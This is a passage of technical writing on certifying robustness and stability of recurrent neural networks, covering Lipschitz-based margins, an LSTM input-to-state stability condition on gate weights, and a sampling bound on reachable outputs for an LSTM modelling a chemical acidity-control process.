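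A Lipschitz bound is also a single number for all sequences, so a sequence in a flat region gets the same bound as one in a steep region. If $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for the margin $m$, the sequence is robust as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is less than $m/L$. If each of the $n$ features in $T$ frames can change by up to $\varepsilon$, that length can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{nT}$. With $m = L = 1$ and 12 features, the method certifies $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.29 for one perturbed frame and about 0.09 for ten.

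Hamelbeck and Schiffer include errors in the initial hidden state, which matter when a controller restarts its model often. If a classifier always starts from zero, one can leave them out, which can only lower the bound.

### Stability conditions for LSTMs

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, give a condition on the weights of an LSTM that guarantees input-to-state stability. This means that the effect of the initial state fades and that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. For inputs between −1 and 1, let $F$, $I$ and $O$ be upper bounds on the forget, input and output gates, each computed from the largest absolute row sum of the gate's weights and bias. The condition is

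$$(1 + O)\,F < 1, \qquad (1 + O)\,I\,\|U_g\|_1 < 1,$$

where $\|U_g\|_1$ is the largest absolute column sum of the candidate's recurrent matrix. The check needs only the weights and takes almost no time, and the guarantee holds for sequences of any length.

The condition is strict. Each of the three bounds is the sigmoid of a nonnegative number, so $O$ is at least ½ and the condition requires $F$ to be below ⅔. At most 1.7 percent of a cell state's original content can then remain after ten steps. An LSTM that relies on its forget gate to remember something for longer will violate the condition, even if it is stable in practice. Engineers can enforce the condition during training, as Bonassi and colleagues did, but the network then loses its long memory.

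The condition limits the size of the state under all permitted inputs. It also can't certify a classification, because a classifier has to give different answers to some of those inputs. A robustness proof needs a limit on the distance between the original run and a perturbed one. This stronger property is called incremental stability, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite work on it for LSTMs and GRUs.

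Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the reachable set that follows from their condition may be far too loose. They therefore estimate the set by sampling. To limit the probability of leaving the estimated set to $p$ with confidence $1 - q$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{2}{p}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{q} + 1\Big)$$

random runs. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, this comes to 2,964. They applied it to an LSTM with five units that imitates a chemical process for controlling acidity, using input sequences of 2,000 steps. The estimated range of outputs was close to that of the simulated process.

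The number of runs does not depend on the length of the sequence or the size of the network, and no relaxation error can build up because every run uses the network itself. But the guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the chosen distribution. Up to 1 percent of those may still leave the set, and an attacker can choose one of them.
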